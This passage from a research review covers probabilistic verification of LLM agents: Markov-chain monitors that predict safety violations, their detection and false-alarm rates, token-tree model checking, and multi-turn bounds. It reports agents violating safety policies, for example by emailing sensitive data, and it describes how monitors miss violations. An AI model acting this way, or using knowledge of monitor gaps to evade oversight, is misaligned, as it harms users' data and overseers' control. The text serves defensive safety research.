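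This chain reaches a violation with probability 1 from every state over an infinite horizon. Dhodapkar and Pishori note that this result applies only to agents that keep running indefinitely. We can learn little from it about the agents in the data, which violated safety in only 3 per cent of debugging runs and 4 per cent of system administration runs. The retrying agent would also fail with probability 1 if its model had no "finished" state.

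They therefore mostly use a horizon of five steps. The estimated risk from the mild level is 85 per cent in communication tasks and below 5 per cent in debugging and system administration. These are point estimates, although the paper gives a 95 per cent interval for each transition probability. For instance, the interval for moving from the critical level to a violation in the pooled chain is 0.05 to 0.10 per step. Over five steps, this gives a risk between 23 and 41 per cent; the published estimate is 29.5 per cent.

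On 72 test runs, the monitor detected 94.7 per cent of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 11.8 per cent of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6 per cent of violations and raised false alarms in 38.2 per cent of safe runs.

The type of task may explain most of these results. Across the 357 runs, all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the other 157. A rule that flags all communication and data-handling tasks and no others would catch 97 per cent of violations and raise false alarms in 12 per cent of safe runs. The Markov chain may still help with the timing of the alarm. The labels are also rough, because the classifier records that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether it removed the sensitive parts first.

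A statistical test rejected the assumption that the next level depends only on the current one. Adding the previous level raised the accuracy of next-step predictions from 75.3 to 81.6 per cent, but left the detection and false-alarm rates unchanged.

### Checking the text itself

A different approach treats the language model's output as the process. The state is the text so far, and each transition adds one token (a word or part of a word). The model supplies the exact transition probabilities, so they don't have to be estimated from data. The difficulty is the number of possible texts, since each step has thousands of possible tokens.

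Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, keep the most likely tokens at each step until their total probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches a limit k. They assign the remaining probability to a single terminal state, then use Storm to check the resulting chain, which covers 2 to 10 tokens in their experiments. The chain has no loops except at its terminal states, because every step makes the text longer.

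One test measured how likely two models, given the opening words of a copyrighted novel, were to produce five more tokens that closely matched the original. The probability was 0.06 for Gemma-2B and 0.33 for Gemma-7B. These figures are exact for the reduced chain but are lower bounds for the full model, because some of the discarded texts might also match. Counting all the discarded probability as matches would give an upper bound. With α = 0.9, five steps can discard up to 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41 of the probability, and more if the limit k applies first. The upper bound for Gemma-7B could therefore be 0.74 or higher.

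Keeping more tokens narrows this range but quickly increases the computation needed. For Mistral-7B, five tokens with α = 0.8 and k = 15 gave about 255,000 states and took more than 13 hours. Nazeri and colleagues explore the same kind of tree but steer the search towards harmful texts. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) likewise treats harmful output as a reachability problem in a Markov chain.

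### Does anyone certify an infinite horizon?

None of these studies appears to bound an infinite-horizon failure probability from both sides.

| Study | Model | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baheri and Wei | MDP with sets of distributions | 10 or 16 executed calls | Upper bound |
| Wang and colleagues | Markov chain | Infinite | Single estimate |
| Koohestani | MDP, updated during the run | Infinite | Single estimates |
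| Dhodapkar and Pishori | Markov chain | Mostly 5 steps | Single estimate |
| Gross and colleagues | Reduced tree of texts | 2 to 10 tokens | Exact for the reduced tree |

*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) uses PRISM to check plans from a language model on a given MDP, taking the worst case over a given set of strategies. Its requirements, such as reaching each goal with probability at least 0.8, have no time limit.

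Loops are common in language model agents, which reread files, rerun failing tests and repeat calls that returned an error. Such repetition doesn't cause problems for the calculation in Baheri and Wei's model, because each executed call uses up one of the T steps. Blocked calls don't count as steps, but in the tests with language models, the fourth blocked call in a row triggers HALT.

Removing the step limit would make most of their bounds useless. On the grid, the worst controller behind the filter enters the unsafe block with probability 0.009 within 16 moves. With unlimited moves, it could keep returning to the risky cells until it slipped, so its risk would probably approach 1. An infinite-horizon bound that covers every controller is informative only if controllers can't keep taking risks forever. To prevent that, the filter could remove every path to harm, or the system could force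 each run to end. For a particular agent, an engineer could instead estimate how often it finishes and include that in the model.

Conversations raise the same problem. If each turn is safe with probability at least 0.99, whatever happened in earlier turns, 100 turns are all safe with probability at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. This bound tends to 0 as the conversation gets longer. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) groups the states of a conversation into modes and obtains a lower bound on safety about twice the simple product. It also gives matching upper bounds, but only for a limited number of turns.

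Repeated calls may also fail for the same reason. A detector that misses personal data in a document once may well miss it again. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that an agent's calls so far and its proposed next call together violate a security policy. The bound holds however the errors are correlated. For example, if a detector fails with probability 0.01 per call, the probability of at least one failure in 50 calls is 0.39 if the failures are independent, 0.01 if they always occur together, and at most 0.5 under any correlation. A Markov chain with one fixed failure probability per call would give 0.39 regardless of the correlation.
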